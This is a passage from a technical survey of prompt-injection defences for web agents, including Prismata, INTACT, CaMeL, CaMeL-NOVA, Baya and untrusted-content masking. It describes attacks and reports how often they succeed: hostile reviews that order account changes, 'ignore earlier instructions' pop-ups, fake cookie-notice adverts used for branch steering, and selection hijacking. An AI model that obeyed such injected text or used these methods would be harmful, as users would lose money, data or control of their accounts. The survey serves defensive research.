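When an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, the harness receives a named action with a recipient, a subject and a body, so code can check where the message is going. A click in a browser carries no such details. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness can't predict what a click will do, because the page's scripts and the site's server determine its effect. The paper concludes that only the site's operator can say which parts of a page to trust.

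Few operators publish such labels, or the maps of requests that CELLMATE needs. On sites without them, a defence has to work out what each element does from the page itself, and an attacker may have written part of that page. Villa and Tan call this the "web entanglement problem". If a second model reads the whole shop page to decide which buttons the agent may use, a hostile review can mislead that model as easily as it misleads the agent.

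### Prismata judges a button by its path

Prismata, Villa and Tan's system, relies on the DOM's tree structure. Each element sits directly inside one other, so a single chain of elements leads from the page's root to the account settings link. The chain might run through the page header and a navigation menu, with the reviews on a different branch. Developers usually wrote everything on the chain, and the names they gave its elements often show what the link is for.

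Each time the agent looks at a page, Prismata does four things:

1. An "action gate" examines every link, button and field separately. A language model sees the user's task, the element's own text and the chain above it, and decides whether the task needs that element. It sees nothing else on the page.
2. A parser works down the tree from the root and labels each branch by its author: the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outsider such as an advertiser.
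3. Another model reads only the task and decides which kinds of author the agent needs. Cancelling a subscription, for example, shouldn't require any reviews or adverts.
4. Ordinary code removes unneeded branches from what the agent sees. Reviews that the task does need stay readable, but the agent can't click anything in them. The code also rejects any action on an element that lacks permission.

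The parser's labelling rule comes from a model of data integrity that Kenneth Biba developed for military computers. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) assigns every program and piece of data an integrity level *I*. Under the strict version of its policy, a program *s* may read data *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*), and may change *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*). So if a program reads one file and changes another, the second file's level can't be higher than the first's. The same is true of any chain of programs and files, so data can't influence anything more trustworthy than itself.

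In Prismata, the model labels each element based only on that element and the ones above it. Code locks the label before revealing the next layer, and no element below it can get a more trusted one. If the developers named a section "review-card", the model can mark the whole branch as user content without reading the text inside. A review in that section that poses as an official notice from the shop can't get a more trusted label, because the model never sees it.

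MITRE cautions that the policy works "only to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned". The 1977 design took the levels from outside the system, whereas in Prismata a language model assigns them while reading the page. How much an attacker can influence that model depends on where the injected text sits:

- **Away from the path.** A review isn't on the path to the account settings, so the action gate makes the same decision whether or not the review exists.
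- **On the path, after a cue.** A reviewer's display name may be on the path to a "message this user" button. If an element above it has the name "user-profile", the parser restricts the branch before it reads the display name.
- **On the path, without a cue.** Both the gate and the parser may read the attacker's text before they decide, so Prismata offers no assurance about that element. The damage stays local, because the text is not on the paths to other elements.

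The gate and the parser each assign an element a permission, and the element gets the lower of the two, so an attacker has to defeat both. In the first two cases, the attacker has no influence over at least one of them, though the model can still make a mistake on its own.

In the worst-case test, a hijacked agent can use only the elements that Prismata left active. For the headphones task, these might include the buy buttons of several products, so the reviewer could make the agent choose the $2,000 pair but not change the user's email address.

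### Clean paths on popular sites

Villa and Tan surveyed 5,664 pages from over 1,500 of the most visited sites to find out how often attackers could get text onto such a path. Half the pages came from a public web archive and half from recordings of people doing tasks online. A language model picked out 90,408 pieces of content that someone other than the developer had written. Only 1,086 of these, or 1.2%, contained anything an agent could click or fill in. For all but 94 of those 1,086, a second model found a cue that came first. The remaining 94 were about 0.1% of the 90,408 pieces.

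Seventy-nine of the 94 were ordinary links. Villa and Tan discount these because following a link changes nothing on a well-built site, leaving 15 buttons and other controls, or 0.017%. The figure that includes links is safer to use, because opening a link can still change an account or leak data.

Attackers don't pick their targets at random, so neither figure is the chance that an attack will work. One exposed button in a site's standard layout may appear on thousands of its pages. The survey also counted as the developer's work anything its first model missed, and the models in Prismata might miss the same things.

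### Tests of Prismata

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the agent. They added pop-ups containing instructions and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with one. The results are averages of three runs.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
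|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False "task completed" message | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Prismata removed or disabled the pop-up 93% of the time on average. Some of the remaining attacks failed only because the agent ignored them. Pop-up adverts are fairly easy to block, since hardly any task needs them. Reviews are harder because a shopping agent has to read them.

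The other tests were small. On WASP, at most one attack in 21 succeeded without Prismata, so the drop to zero is weak evidence that it works. On 20 WebArena tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 65 to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. With so few tasks, the true success rate with Prismata could be as high as 14%.

Villa and Tan also had an expert label 20 WebArena pages by hand, which took about an hour per page. They compared the elements left available by the expert's labels with those left available by six models' labels. For every model, the expert's labels also allowed more than 93% of the elements that the model's labels allowed. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate, 98.7%, but its labels also blocked 17% of the elements the expert's labels allowed. At these rates, if a model's labels left 100 elements available on a page, an expert would have blocked between one and seven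 of them, and one might be enough for an attack.

### INTACT records who wrote each element

When a third-party script writes content into a shop's page, browsers attribute that content to the shop, and a model that infers authorship from cues may make the same mistake. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records who wrote what as the page loads, so it doesn't rely on a model to work this out.

Before the page's own scripts start, INTACT wraps the browser functions that scripts use to create and change elements. When a script calls one of these functions, the wrapper reads the call stack (the browser's list of functions currently running) and records which script made the call. INTACT treats an element as untrusted if a third party's script created or changed it, if it is in a third party's frame, or if INTACT can't identify the script that wrote it.

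The technique comes from research on blocking adverts. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) traced each change on a page to the script responsible so that a classifier could recognise adverts and trackers. Its successor, *WebGraph* (2021), recorded the elements that scripts create, much as INTACT does.

AdGraph did its tracing inside a modified browser because reading the call stack can fail. Iqbal and colleagues noted that code assembled while a page runs can hide its origin. A hostile script can also take an unwrapped copy of a browser function from a new frame before the recorder starts there. INTACT tags assembled code with its source and starts recording in each frame before that frame's scripts run. INTACT still depends on scripts not tampering with the recorder. Iqbal suggests moving the recorder into the browser to remove that weakness.

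In September 2026, Iqbal ran INTACT on the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites. INTACT attributed 22.7% of an average page's elements to third parties, compared with 10% in the browser's own records. Across all the pages, the browser missed 58.7% of third-party elements, including 90% of those that accept text and 92% of those that can submit a form. On two thirds of the pages, third-party scripts had also changed elements that the site had created.

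The results are a problem for any defence that trusts content because it has the site's origin, as Chrome's agent does when it decides which frames to hide. They may also affect Prismata, which treats content as the developer's unless something in the page suggests otherwise. But nobody has measured how many of these elements Prismata would mislabel.

### A table of what each element can do

INTACT also records what an agent can do with each element and what might happen as a result. Iqbal wrote 76 rules based on the web's technical standards, plus 14 that adjust the result for an element's surroundings. They cover ten kinds of interaction, such as clicking and typing, and thirteen kinds of effect, such as opening an address or sending a request. Here are some examples:

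| Element | What the agent may do | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heading outside any link or button | Nothing | None |
| Text inside a link | Click | Opens an address, which sends a request |
| Disabled button | Nothing | None |
| Text field on the site's own page, outside a form | Type | A local change that the user can undo |
| Text field in a third party's frame | Type | The third party can read the text |
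| Custom element with no declared role | Nothing | Unknown |

The rule for custom elements is strict because a site's script defines what they do. Some sites build their buttons as custom elements, and an agent using INTACT can't press them unless the developer has declared them as buttons.

The table doesn't show what a click means to the user. INTACT can detect that a button will send a request, but not that the request will buy a $2,000 pair of headphones. Its protection against injected instructions comes mainly from how it plans.

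### Planning one element at a time

INTACT shows the model one page element at a time instead of the whole page. Each call to the model contains the user's request, the current element's markup and a short log of the planner's decisions so far. The model outputs whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. Code then attaches the output to that element, so the model can't name a different one.

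When a user asks for paper towels on a shop's website, for example, the model decides to type "paper towels" in the search box. Two elements later it reaches a button labelled "Search". It can see from the log that it has just typed something in the same form, so it decides to click. The log contains the type of action and the kind of element, but none of the text from other elements.

A hostile review might contain an instruction to open the account settings. The model reads this instruction only when it is deciding what to do with the review, which it can't click. When it decides what to do with the account settings link, the review is no longer in its input.

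Large pages have too many elements for this to be practical. The home page of the film database IMDb has 3,355. INTACT therefore cuts the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, asks the model which chunk suits the task best, and goes through only that chunk element by element. The model reads whole chunks to make this choice, so an attacker can draw it to the wrong part of the page. The task may then fail, but the attacker can't direct an action on another element.

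Finally, the harness checks each planned step against the table of powers and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

### Attacks on 1,091 real pages

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 of the crawled pages and told the model to obey any instructions it found, even if they conflicted with the user's task. When the model planned each task after seeing the whole page at once, it followed 797 attacks (73.1%). The true figure is probably higher, because Iqbal reran 20 of the attacks the model had not followed, and it followed 18 of them at least once in two further tries. With INTACT, 140 attacks (12.8%) got through the planner, and each would at most have led to a request for the user's consent.

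In 545 of the attacks, the attacker added a note telling the agent to click something elsewhere on the page. Only eight of these had any effect against INTACT, and in those cases the model tried to click the note itself, which the harness would have refused. In the other 546 attacks, the attacker added a text box and told the agent to copy text from the page into it. The whole-page planner copied the text in 63% of these cases, while INTACT never did, because the model call about the attacker's box contained no other text from the page. But 132 of these attacks still led to a step on the attacker's own elements, usually a click on a "Continue" button that looked like part of an ordinary form.

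In the worst-case test, every text box the planner reached could produce a consent request, so the 12.8% would rise. The attacker would still have no direct control over the calls about the shop's own buttons, but could influence them slightly through the log.

Consent prompts are useful only if they are rare enough for the user to pay attention. Without an attack, INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of the 1,091 tasks. In 58 of those, the third party was a service that runs cookie dialogs, and in 22, INTACT wrongly treated the site's own second domain as a third party.

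Each call also includes the user's request, which may contain private data. In a demonstration on a checkout page, a payment provider hid a field for the names of the items in the shopping basket. The whole-page planner filled it in, but INTACT didn't. INTACT could still fill in a hidden field for the card number, because the user had put the number in the request. The harness would prompt the user for consent if the field belonged to a third party, but not if it belonged to the site, as in Ghost Field Exfiltration.

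### Two ways to decide whom to trust

Prismata and INTACT have nearly opposite weaknesses. Prismata depends on a model to recognise content from outsiders, then shows the agent all the remaining content together. INTACT uses code to identify third parties but trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, including customer reviews.

| | Prismata | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether to trust content | Language models, from the page's structure | Code, from the script or frame it came from |
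| Customer reviews | Hidden or read-only | Trusted, but with no effect on other elements |
| Text written into the page by a third-party script | Trusted unless a cue gives it away | Any action needs the user's consent |
| Comparing several products | Possible | Not possible |

An injection in an ordinary text review can do little against INTACT, because the agent can't click or type in the review. But if the shop lets customers post links, a reviewer could add one with text that persuades the model to open it. The link would come from the shop's server, so the harness would click it without asking. Prismata would try to make that link read-only, but read-only labels could be too strict on a marketplace, where the agent has to click listings that sellers wrote. Villa and Tan acknowledge that some tasks need untrusted content to keep all its functions, and leave those tasks for future work.

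Prismata and INTACT differ most on tasks that involve several page elements at once. To find the best headphones under $200, an agent has to compare prices and reviews from different parts of the page. Prismata's agent can do this because it reads the filtered page as a whole, but this also lets a review influence which product it chooses. INTACT's planner never sees two products together, which protects the choice from hostile reviews but also prevents the planner from comparing products.

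Iqbal reports that INTACT loses functionality on 3.7% of tasks, but this figure is probably too low. It comes from a language model that judged written plans the agent never carried out. The judge counted a loss only when the whole-page plan was clearly suitable and INTACT's was not, and it couldn't decide on about a third of the plans. Where it did decide, it approved 92% of the whole-page plans and 85% of INTACT's. INTACT's plans also lacked 30% of the steps in the whole-page plans, about half of them because they were outside the chosen chunk.

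Both systems are slow. INTACT typically needed 55 model calls to plan a task on one page, which took 83 seconds compared with 2.5 for the whole-page planner. These figures exclude seven pages on which planning took more than 15 minutes. The cost roughly doubled but was still under half a cent per task. Most elements are irrelevant, so INTACT could decide about many of them in parallel. Iqbal estimates that this would reduce the typical time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built the parallel version.

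Villa and Tan measured Prismata on 20 complete tasks. It raised the model cost from $1.11 to $1.62 and the total time spent on model requests from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds. Some requests run in parallel, so the user's wait may grow by less. Prismata saves its labels and reuses them on pages with the same layout. Without this reuse, the 20 tasks would have cost $2.92 more.

### Attacks outside both designs

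Neither Prismata nor INTACT defends against a hostile site owner. The owner of a fake shop writes both the paths that Prismata relies on and the elements that INTACT trusts, so either system might let the agent enter the user's card details.

Both also exclude attackers who can run a script in the site's own page. Iqbal reasons that such a script can already read the page and click its buttons without the agent's help. That is true for the shop, but the script would need the agent's help to do the same in a mailbox that the agent can also use. INTACT considers one page at a time and doesn't cover attacks that spread over several.

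An attacker can also stop the agent from finishing its task. A decoy can lead INTACT's planner to the wrong chunk, or a fake "Continue" button can halt the task while the harness waits for consent. Iqbal leaves such attacks for future work. Prismata can block a task even without an attacker if it misclassifies a necessary button as irrelevant, and a few of WebArena's ordinary tasks probably failed for this reason.

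Attacks within the scope of the user's task also remain possible. Prismata doesn't try to stop reviews from influencing a purchase. INTACT blocks instructions that point to another element, but a marketplace seller can write persuasive text in the link to their own product. The model reads that text when deciding whether to click the link. If the marketplace's server delivered the listing, the harness opens it without asking the user.

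## Can the agent fix its plan before it reads the page?

In Prismata and INTACT, the model still chooses each action while reading text from the page. An agent could instead choose all its actions from the user's request alone, before opening the page. A review on the page could then no longer add a step, although it could still influence the result.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the design assumes it might "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary code, called the controller, passes data between them.

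Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs commands for the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so an instruction in the email never reaches it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

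Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also try to trick the user through a summary, for example into pasting private data into the attacker's website.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses another gap in the pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which an assistant has to message Bob about a meeting. It reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends the message there. Someone who posts a false address in the channel can't add a step to this plan, but will receive the message meant for Bob.

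In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan at once as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending a message to an address from an untrusted source. Willison welcomed CaMeL as an improvement on the original pattern.

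A finished program can also be checked before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of its possible states, then uses a program called a model checker to search every path through the diagram for rule violations. One rule forbids payments whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner, which repairs the plan. The diagram lets a loop repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

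### A program that buys headphones

For the request "add the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to my cart", the planner could write this:

```
products = search_products("noise-cancelling headphones")
choices = products that are in stock, have a rating and cost under $200
if choices is empty: tell the user and stop
best = the product in choices with the highest rating
add_to_cart(best, quantity = 1)
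```

The program contacts the shop twice, once to search and once to fill the cart. Ordinary code does everything in between, and no model runs after the planner has finished.

None of the malicious reviewer's three original attacks is possible here. The program can't change the user's email address because it has no call to the account settings and can't add one while running. It can't choose the $2,000 pair because its code only accepts prices below $200. It also can't post the card details in a reply, because it never reads them and has no step for replying. It fetches only the ratings, not the reviews, though the ratings can still be fake.

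If the user wants the pair that is most comfortable on long flights, the program has to use the reviews. It can give each product's reviews to a quarantined model in a separate call, ask for a comfort score from 1 to 10, and pick the product with the highest score. A hostile review could raise its own product's score to 10, which is outcome manipulation, but it couldn't bypass the price limit, which the code still enforces, or lower a rival's score.

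The program must never run the quarantined model's answer as code, because an attacker could then add steps to the plan. Piet and colleagues therefore propose an interpreter that disables functions that run text as code and rejects any answer of the wrong type. An answer of the right type can still be false. If a program approves a software change whenever the quarantined model answers "valid", an attacker only has to make the model give that answer. Fixing the plan limits which actions an attacker can cause, but an action already in the plan may still be harmful.

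### Planning for screens the planner can't see

Few websites offer agents functions like search_products and add_to_cart. An agent that has only a browser must click and type, and the planner has to write those steps for pages it has never seen. Many buttons appear only after an earlier click, and a cookie notice may cover the page.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In their method, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner predicts what might be on the screen and writes a branch for each possibility. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The result (OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN) determines which branch runs. To click something, the program describes it to the vision model and receives coordinates.

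In a sample plan for finding a database of natural products, GPT-5 wrote separate branches for when the computer shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop. The plan also tries four descriptions of the button that closes a cookie notice. The table compares the average size of such plans with that of the plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where the assistant has named tools.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo, named tools | Screen, basic CaMeL | Screen, CaMeL-NOVA |
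|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |

About half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallback branches that the program doesn't use on any given run, but they are still worth having. Given up to three attempts at each of 60 tasks, basic CaMeL solved 11 and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Chrome, office software and other programs. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks they could score. CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as the vision model, solved 62 of those 109 within five attempts, so the paper reports that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. But it solved only 31 of them, or 28%, on the first attempt. A user would need some way to tell which of the five attempts had worked. They also limited the undefended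 Claude to 15 steps per task. Claude scored 38% under that limit, compared with a published 58% with 50 steps, so CaMeL-NOVA probably keeps an even smaller share of Claude's full ability.

The paper also reports a gain for UI-TARS, a much smaller vision model. UI-TARS solved 77 tasks within three attempts with CaMeL-NOVA, compared with 60 in a single attempt without a defence. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved only 51 on the first attempt, so the gain seems to come from the extra attempts.

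These results should improve with newer models, because the choice of planner affected them far more than the choice of vision model. Three very different vision models each solved 65 to 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts, while nine planners each solved between 4 and 12 of 17 tasks.

### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still influence which steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. False content on the page sends the program down a branch that the plan already contains. In an average CaMeL-NOVA plan, 24 of the 40 branches depend on a model's description of the screen.

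Their simplest attack is an advert that looks like a cookie notice. Nearly every browsing plan includes steps to find such a notice and click "accept". The vision model returns the advert's coordinates, the program clicks there, and the attacker's site opens. If the advertising network checks where adverts lead, the attacker can link to an innocent site with laxer rules and place a second fake notice there. The program can't detect the attack, because the plan allows for a cookie notice on every new page and doesn't record which page is open.

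A second attack changes the pixels of a banner on drugs.com. The program needed the link to a natural products database, but UI-TARS returned the position of a link to one particular drug, with a plausible reason for the choice. This attack requires access to the model's internal calculations, which anyone can get for UI-TARS because its weights are public.

CaMeL's policies don't help much here, because a click carries no details for them to check. Foerster and colleagues left the policies out and tried two cross-checks instead:

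- **Comparing the click with the DOM.** A second model checks whether the chosen position matches the page's elements. In ten runs, it caught six fake cookie notices in standard Google adverts, which carry the label "Advertisement" in the DOM. It fails on HTML5 adverts, where the advertiser writes the markup and can make the label disappear.
- **Asking another vision model.** A model from a different company examines the screenshot and the first model's answer. It caught five of ten fake notices in HTML5 adverts.

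The DOM check raised a false alarm on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second vision model on 3, although each task had up to five attempts. Genuine cookie notices caused almost all the false alarms. Some plans resisted the attack without either check, because they searched only for buttons, which a standard Google advert can't contain. The pixel attack got past both checks, even when they were set to tolerate many false alarms. Both checks are detectors, so their weakness against attacks designed for them is unsurprising.

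Some of an attacker's goals are much harder to reach by branch steering than others. Opening the attacker's site or stalling the task takes one wrong answer from the vision model. To divert a bank transfer, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer and at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient's field and one about the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something private and sends something out.

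A redirect may lead to more harm than this ranking suggests. Once the program is on the attacker's page, everything the vision model reports about the screen comes from the attacker. If the next step is to type a delivery address, the fake shop receives it.

### Named operations instead of clicks

Piet and colleagues, at UC Berkeley, argue that even when an agent's program is fixed in advance, the page can still change what its clicks do. They think web agents should by default "compile" each task into a program that calls named operations, such as search_products, each implemented in trusted code. They call this approach compile-and-execute. An advert that imitates a button on the screen can't replace one of these operations.

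Restricting an agent to named operations doesn't by itself stop control-flow hijacking. An agent that decides step by step may read a hostile review through a get_reviews function and then call add_to_cart, even though the user asked only for a summary. To prevent this, the program has to be written before the agent reads the reviews.

Six annotators labelled the WebArena tasks by hand to see how many would let the agent settle its plan before reading the page. They judged that 81% need only ordinary code once the program is written. The other 19% also need a quarantined model to interpret text, for instance to find dissatisfied customers among a product's reviewers. They found no task that needed a new plan halfway through. The share of tasks that need only code ranged from 91% on the code-hosting site to 9% on a copy of Wikipedia, where the answers are in prose.

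The annotators assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy set of operations, and no agent attempted the tasks. Real sites offer much less. WebArena's forum, for example, has only 16 operations, enough for a third of its tasks. Benchmark tasks also tend to be clearer than real requests, so the share for real requests is probably lower.

### Baya

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, describe Baya, a working system from the same Berkeley group. It has four stages:

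1. Before any task, a developer builds an interface for the website by hand. It combines the site's own operations with scripts that drive a browser where no operation exists. For each operation, the interface documents the inputs, effects and possible errors.
2. A coding agent with no network access reads the user's task, searches the interface's documentation and writes a Python program. It tests the program on invented responses.
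3. A separate process runs the program on the live site with the user's login.
4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error message and can revise the program, up to three times.

The last stage needs the most care because an error message could carry an attacker's text back to the planner. Baya passes on only messages that the interface generates, such as an error about an invalid search filter. These messages must never include a review, a username or any other value from the site. If an operation quoted a review in its error message, an injection could reach the planner. Chow and colleagues consider such an interface broken and outside their threat model, and they report no attack aimed at this channel.

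Baya was tested on 581 WebArena tasks from four sites, using three models. It was compared with two reactive agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. One had only a browser, while the other could also use Baya's interface. The table also includes a defence that masks untrusted parts of the page from the model that acts, which could be tested only on the code-hosting site.

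| Agent | Tasks completed | WASP injections that diverted the agent | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s | $0.16 |
| Reactive, browser and interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s | $0.70 |
| Masking, code-hosting site only | 75.3% | 0% | 469 s | $4.01 |

About half of Baya's advantage over the browser-only agent comes from the interface, since the reactive agent also did better with it. The benefit of planning first depended on the model. Baya's completion rate was 22.9 percentage points higher than that of the better reactive agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.4 points higher with GPT-5.6 Luna. On both shopping sites, GPT-5.6 Luna did better as a reactive agent with the interface than with Baya. Some shopping tasks are easier in a browser. Repeating an old order takes one click on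 "Reorder", but a program has to find the order, create a cart, add the item and supply the addresses and payment details.

On the code-hosting site alone, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, far more than masking did. None of the 48 attacks there diverted the agent under either defence.

The 25.5% is the average rate at which injections diverted the browser-only agent, which never completed the attacker's goal. The reactive agent with the interface did so only when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the forum, in 5.6% of cases. Baya's zero is also expected, because its planner never sees the injected text. The test shows that the researchers built the system correctly for these attacks, but the main reason to think Baya is secure is its design. Baya completed only 61% of WASP's harmless forum tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the reactive agents completed 92% and 100%.

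Baya takes more than five times as long as the browser-only agent, mostly because it writes and tests a new program for each task. A user who places the same order every month could reuse the program and avoid most of this delay. The figures don't include the work of building the interfaces.

Only 11 of Baya's 627 programs used a model at run time, far below the 19% that the hand labels suggest. One likely reason is that the tests didn't include the map or Wikipedia. Another is that about a sixth of the programs used approximate text matching instead. Text matching gives an injection no model to influence, but it can miss relevant text that is worded differently. Chow and colleagues give the example of finding reviewers who think a product's ear cups are too small, since such reviewers may not use the word "small".

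### When the steps are in the content

Some requests ask the agent to follow instructions it hasn't read yet. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to look up an email from their boss and carry out the instructions in it. Nobody can write the program for this request in advance, because its steps depend on the email. To carry out the request, the agent has to take instructions from what it reads, which the design forbids.

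Even without an attack, the program can recover only from problems that the plan allows for. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, whereas a reactive agent would correct the mistake and try again.

Handing the task to an ordinary reactive agent after a failure would let injections back in. Piet and colleagues suggest three safer responses. The agent can stop and report the problem, write a new program from the error code and the user's clarification, or, if the user agrees, switch to a reactive mode with fewer powers, such as read-only access. They still consider reactive agents better for open-ended exploration, sites that change often and tasks that span many sites. Baya would be a poor fit for searching a dozen unfamiliar shops for headphones, for example.

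### Who writes the site's interface?

Baya treats its interface as fully trusted, so someone has to write it carefully and keep it up to date. The code-hosting site alone has 1,028 operations. A model could write the functions by exploring a site, but it would read reviews and comments along the way. Piet and colleagues warn that a hostile review could make the model write a get_reviews function that also sends data to the attacker, and every later task would use that function.

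One proposal is to build the functions from the site's source code, or from traffic recorded on test accounts that contain no strangers' text. Software can then check that each function makes only the requests it declares, and a person can review the code. Nobody has yet shown that this works for large numbers of sites.

Websites could also supply the operations. The Web Model Context Protocol (WebMCP) lets a page register named tools for agents in the browser, each with a description and a list of parameters. Chrome (2026) is testing it with sites that sign up, and the design may still change.

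Chrome's June 2026 guidance for agent developers warns that a site can hide instructions in these tools' names, parameters or descriptions, and that an honest site's tool can return a hostile comment. Fixing the plan first protects against the comment, but the planner has to read the descriptions to write its program, so a hostile description still reaches the model that the design is meant to shield.

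Separate Chrome guidance for websites describes labels that a site can attach to its tools to mark them as read-only, likely to return untrusted content, or consequential, like a money transfer. Developers should assume that a tool changes something unless its label or description clearly indicates otherwise. Because the site writes the labels itself, a hostile site might avoid a confirmation prompt by labelling a purchase as read-only. For dishonest sites, the guidance relies on other measures, such as restricting the agent to origins relevant to the task.

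The guidance doesn't recommend fixing the plan before reading a tool's results. The closest it comes is a "critic", a second model that compares each proposed call with the user's request, usually without seeing untrusted content. WebMCP as it stands would also be awkward for a planner like Baya's. Pages register their tools by running a script, so the planner can't get a full list without opening the pages first. Other companies' scripts also run in those pages and could presumably register tools in the shop's name. A planner would need a list collected and checked beforehand.

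## Can untrusted text be hidden from the model that acts?

Masking lets an agent work without a list of the site's operations. The harness covers everything on the page that a stranger could have written, then the agent looks at the page and chooses one action at a time. On the shop page, the agent sees the menus, the prices, the buy button and a numbered placeholder for each review.

Masking differs from filtering because it selects text to hide by who could have written it. It hides honest and malicious reviews alike, so a reviewer gains nothing by rewording an injection. PixieBrix's rule for hiding all reviews works the same way, but newer systems also let the agent send queries about the hidden text.

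### Placeholders and restricted questions

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes one such system, UCM. The site's owner marks each element that holds untrusted content, including images. A script replaces the content with a placeholder such as "review:3", and does the same for anything the page adds later. The agent works from screenshots of the masked page and can still click placeholders that serve as links or buttons.

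To learn about a review, the agent sends a question to a quarantined model, which reads the review but has no tools. The agent also specifies the form of the answer: yes or no, a number within a stated range, a date, or one of up to ten listed options. Code discards the model's reasoning and passes on the answer only if it has that form. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element during a task, and its instructions forbid using the options to spell out hidden text letter by letter.

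The restriction on answers comes from Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They argue that an instruction needs free text, so it can't be passed on as a number, a yes or no, or an option the developer has checked beforehand. In their shopping agent, a quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The model that acts receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

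Jacob and colleagues tested this agent and two others with and without the restriction:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, unrestricted | Attacks that succeeded, restricted | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings by email | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

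The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often because bug reports explain problems in words, but it received only categories, file numbers and line numbers. Finding a workable set of fields for it also took considerable testing. UCM avoids that work by letting the agent write its own questions as it goes.

### What a false "yes" can do

Suppose the user wants headphones that are comfortable on long flights. The agent asks for a yes or no on whether the person who wrote "review:3" found them comfortable. The review contains an instruction to open the account settings and replace the user's email address.

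In the worst-case test, the attacker chooses the quarantined model's reply. If the reply is the attacker's instruction, code rejects it because it is neither "yes" nor "no", so the agent never receives it. But the attacker can also choose "yes" when the headphones hurt, and code can't distinguish a false "yes" from a true one.

A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among ten options carries about 3.3 bits. Five choices among ten options about one review give the attacker at most 100,000 combinations, or 16.6 bits. That is enough for a short code, but the agent has no key to decode it and treats each answer only as a reply to its own question. A number from a very wide range would carry more, as would a long list of answers, which is why Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

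The harm from a false answer depends on the question. A false "yes" about comfort leads to a bad purchase. If the user had asked the agent to cancel an order whenever a reviewer reported a fire hazard, a false "yes" would cancel the order.

### Selection hijacking and pooled reviews

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for attacks on the code-hosting site GitLab. The test assumed that the attacker could dictate every answer from the quarantined model. Most of the attacks Claude found only made the agent fail or give up. Two were forms of what the paper calls selection hijacking, in which the agent picks the attacker's item from a list of masked ones.

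In the first, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". UCM hides project names because users choose them, so the agent goes through the projects, asking whether each one is "dotfiles", and acts on the first "yes". If that "yes" is false, the agent invites Marko to a project that the attacker planted in the list.

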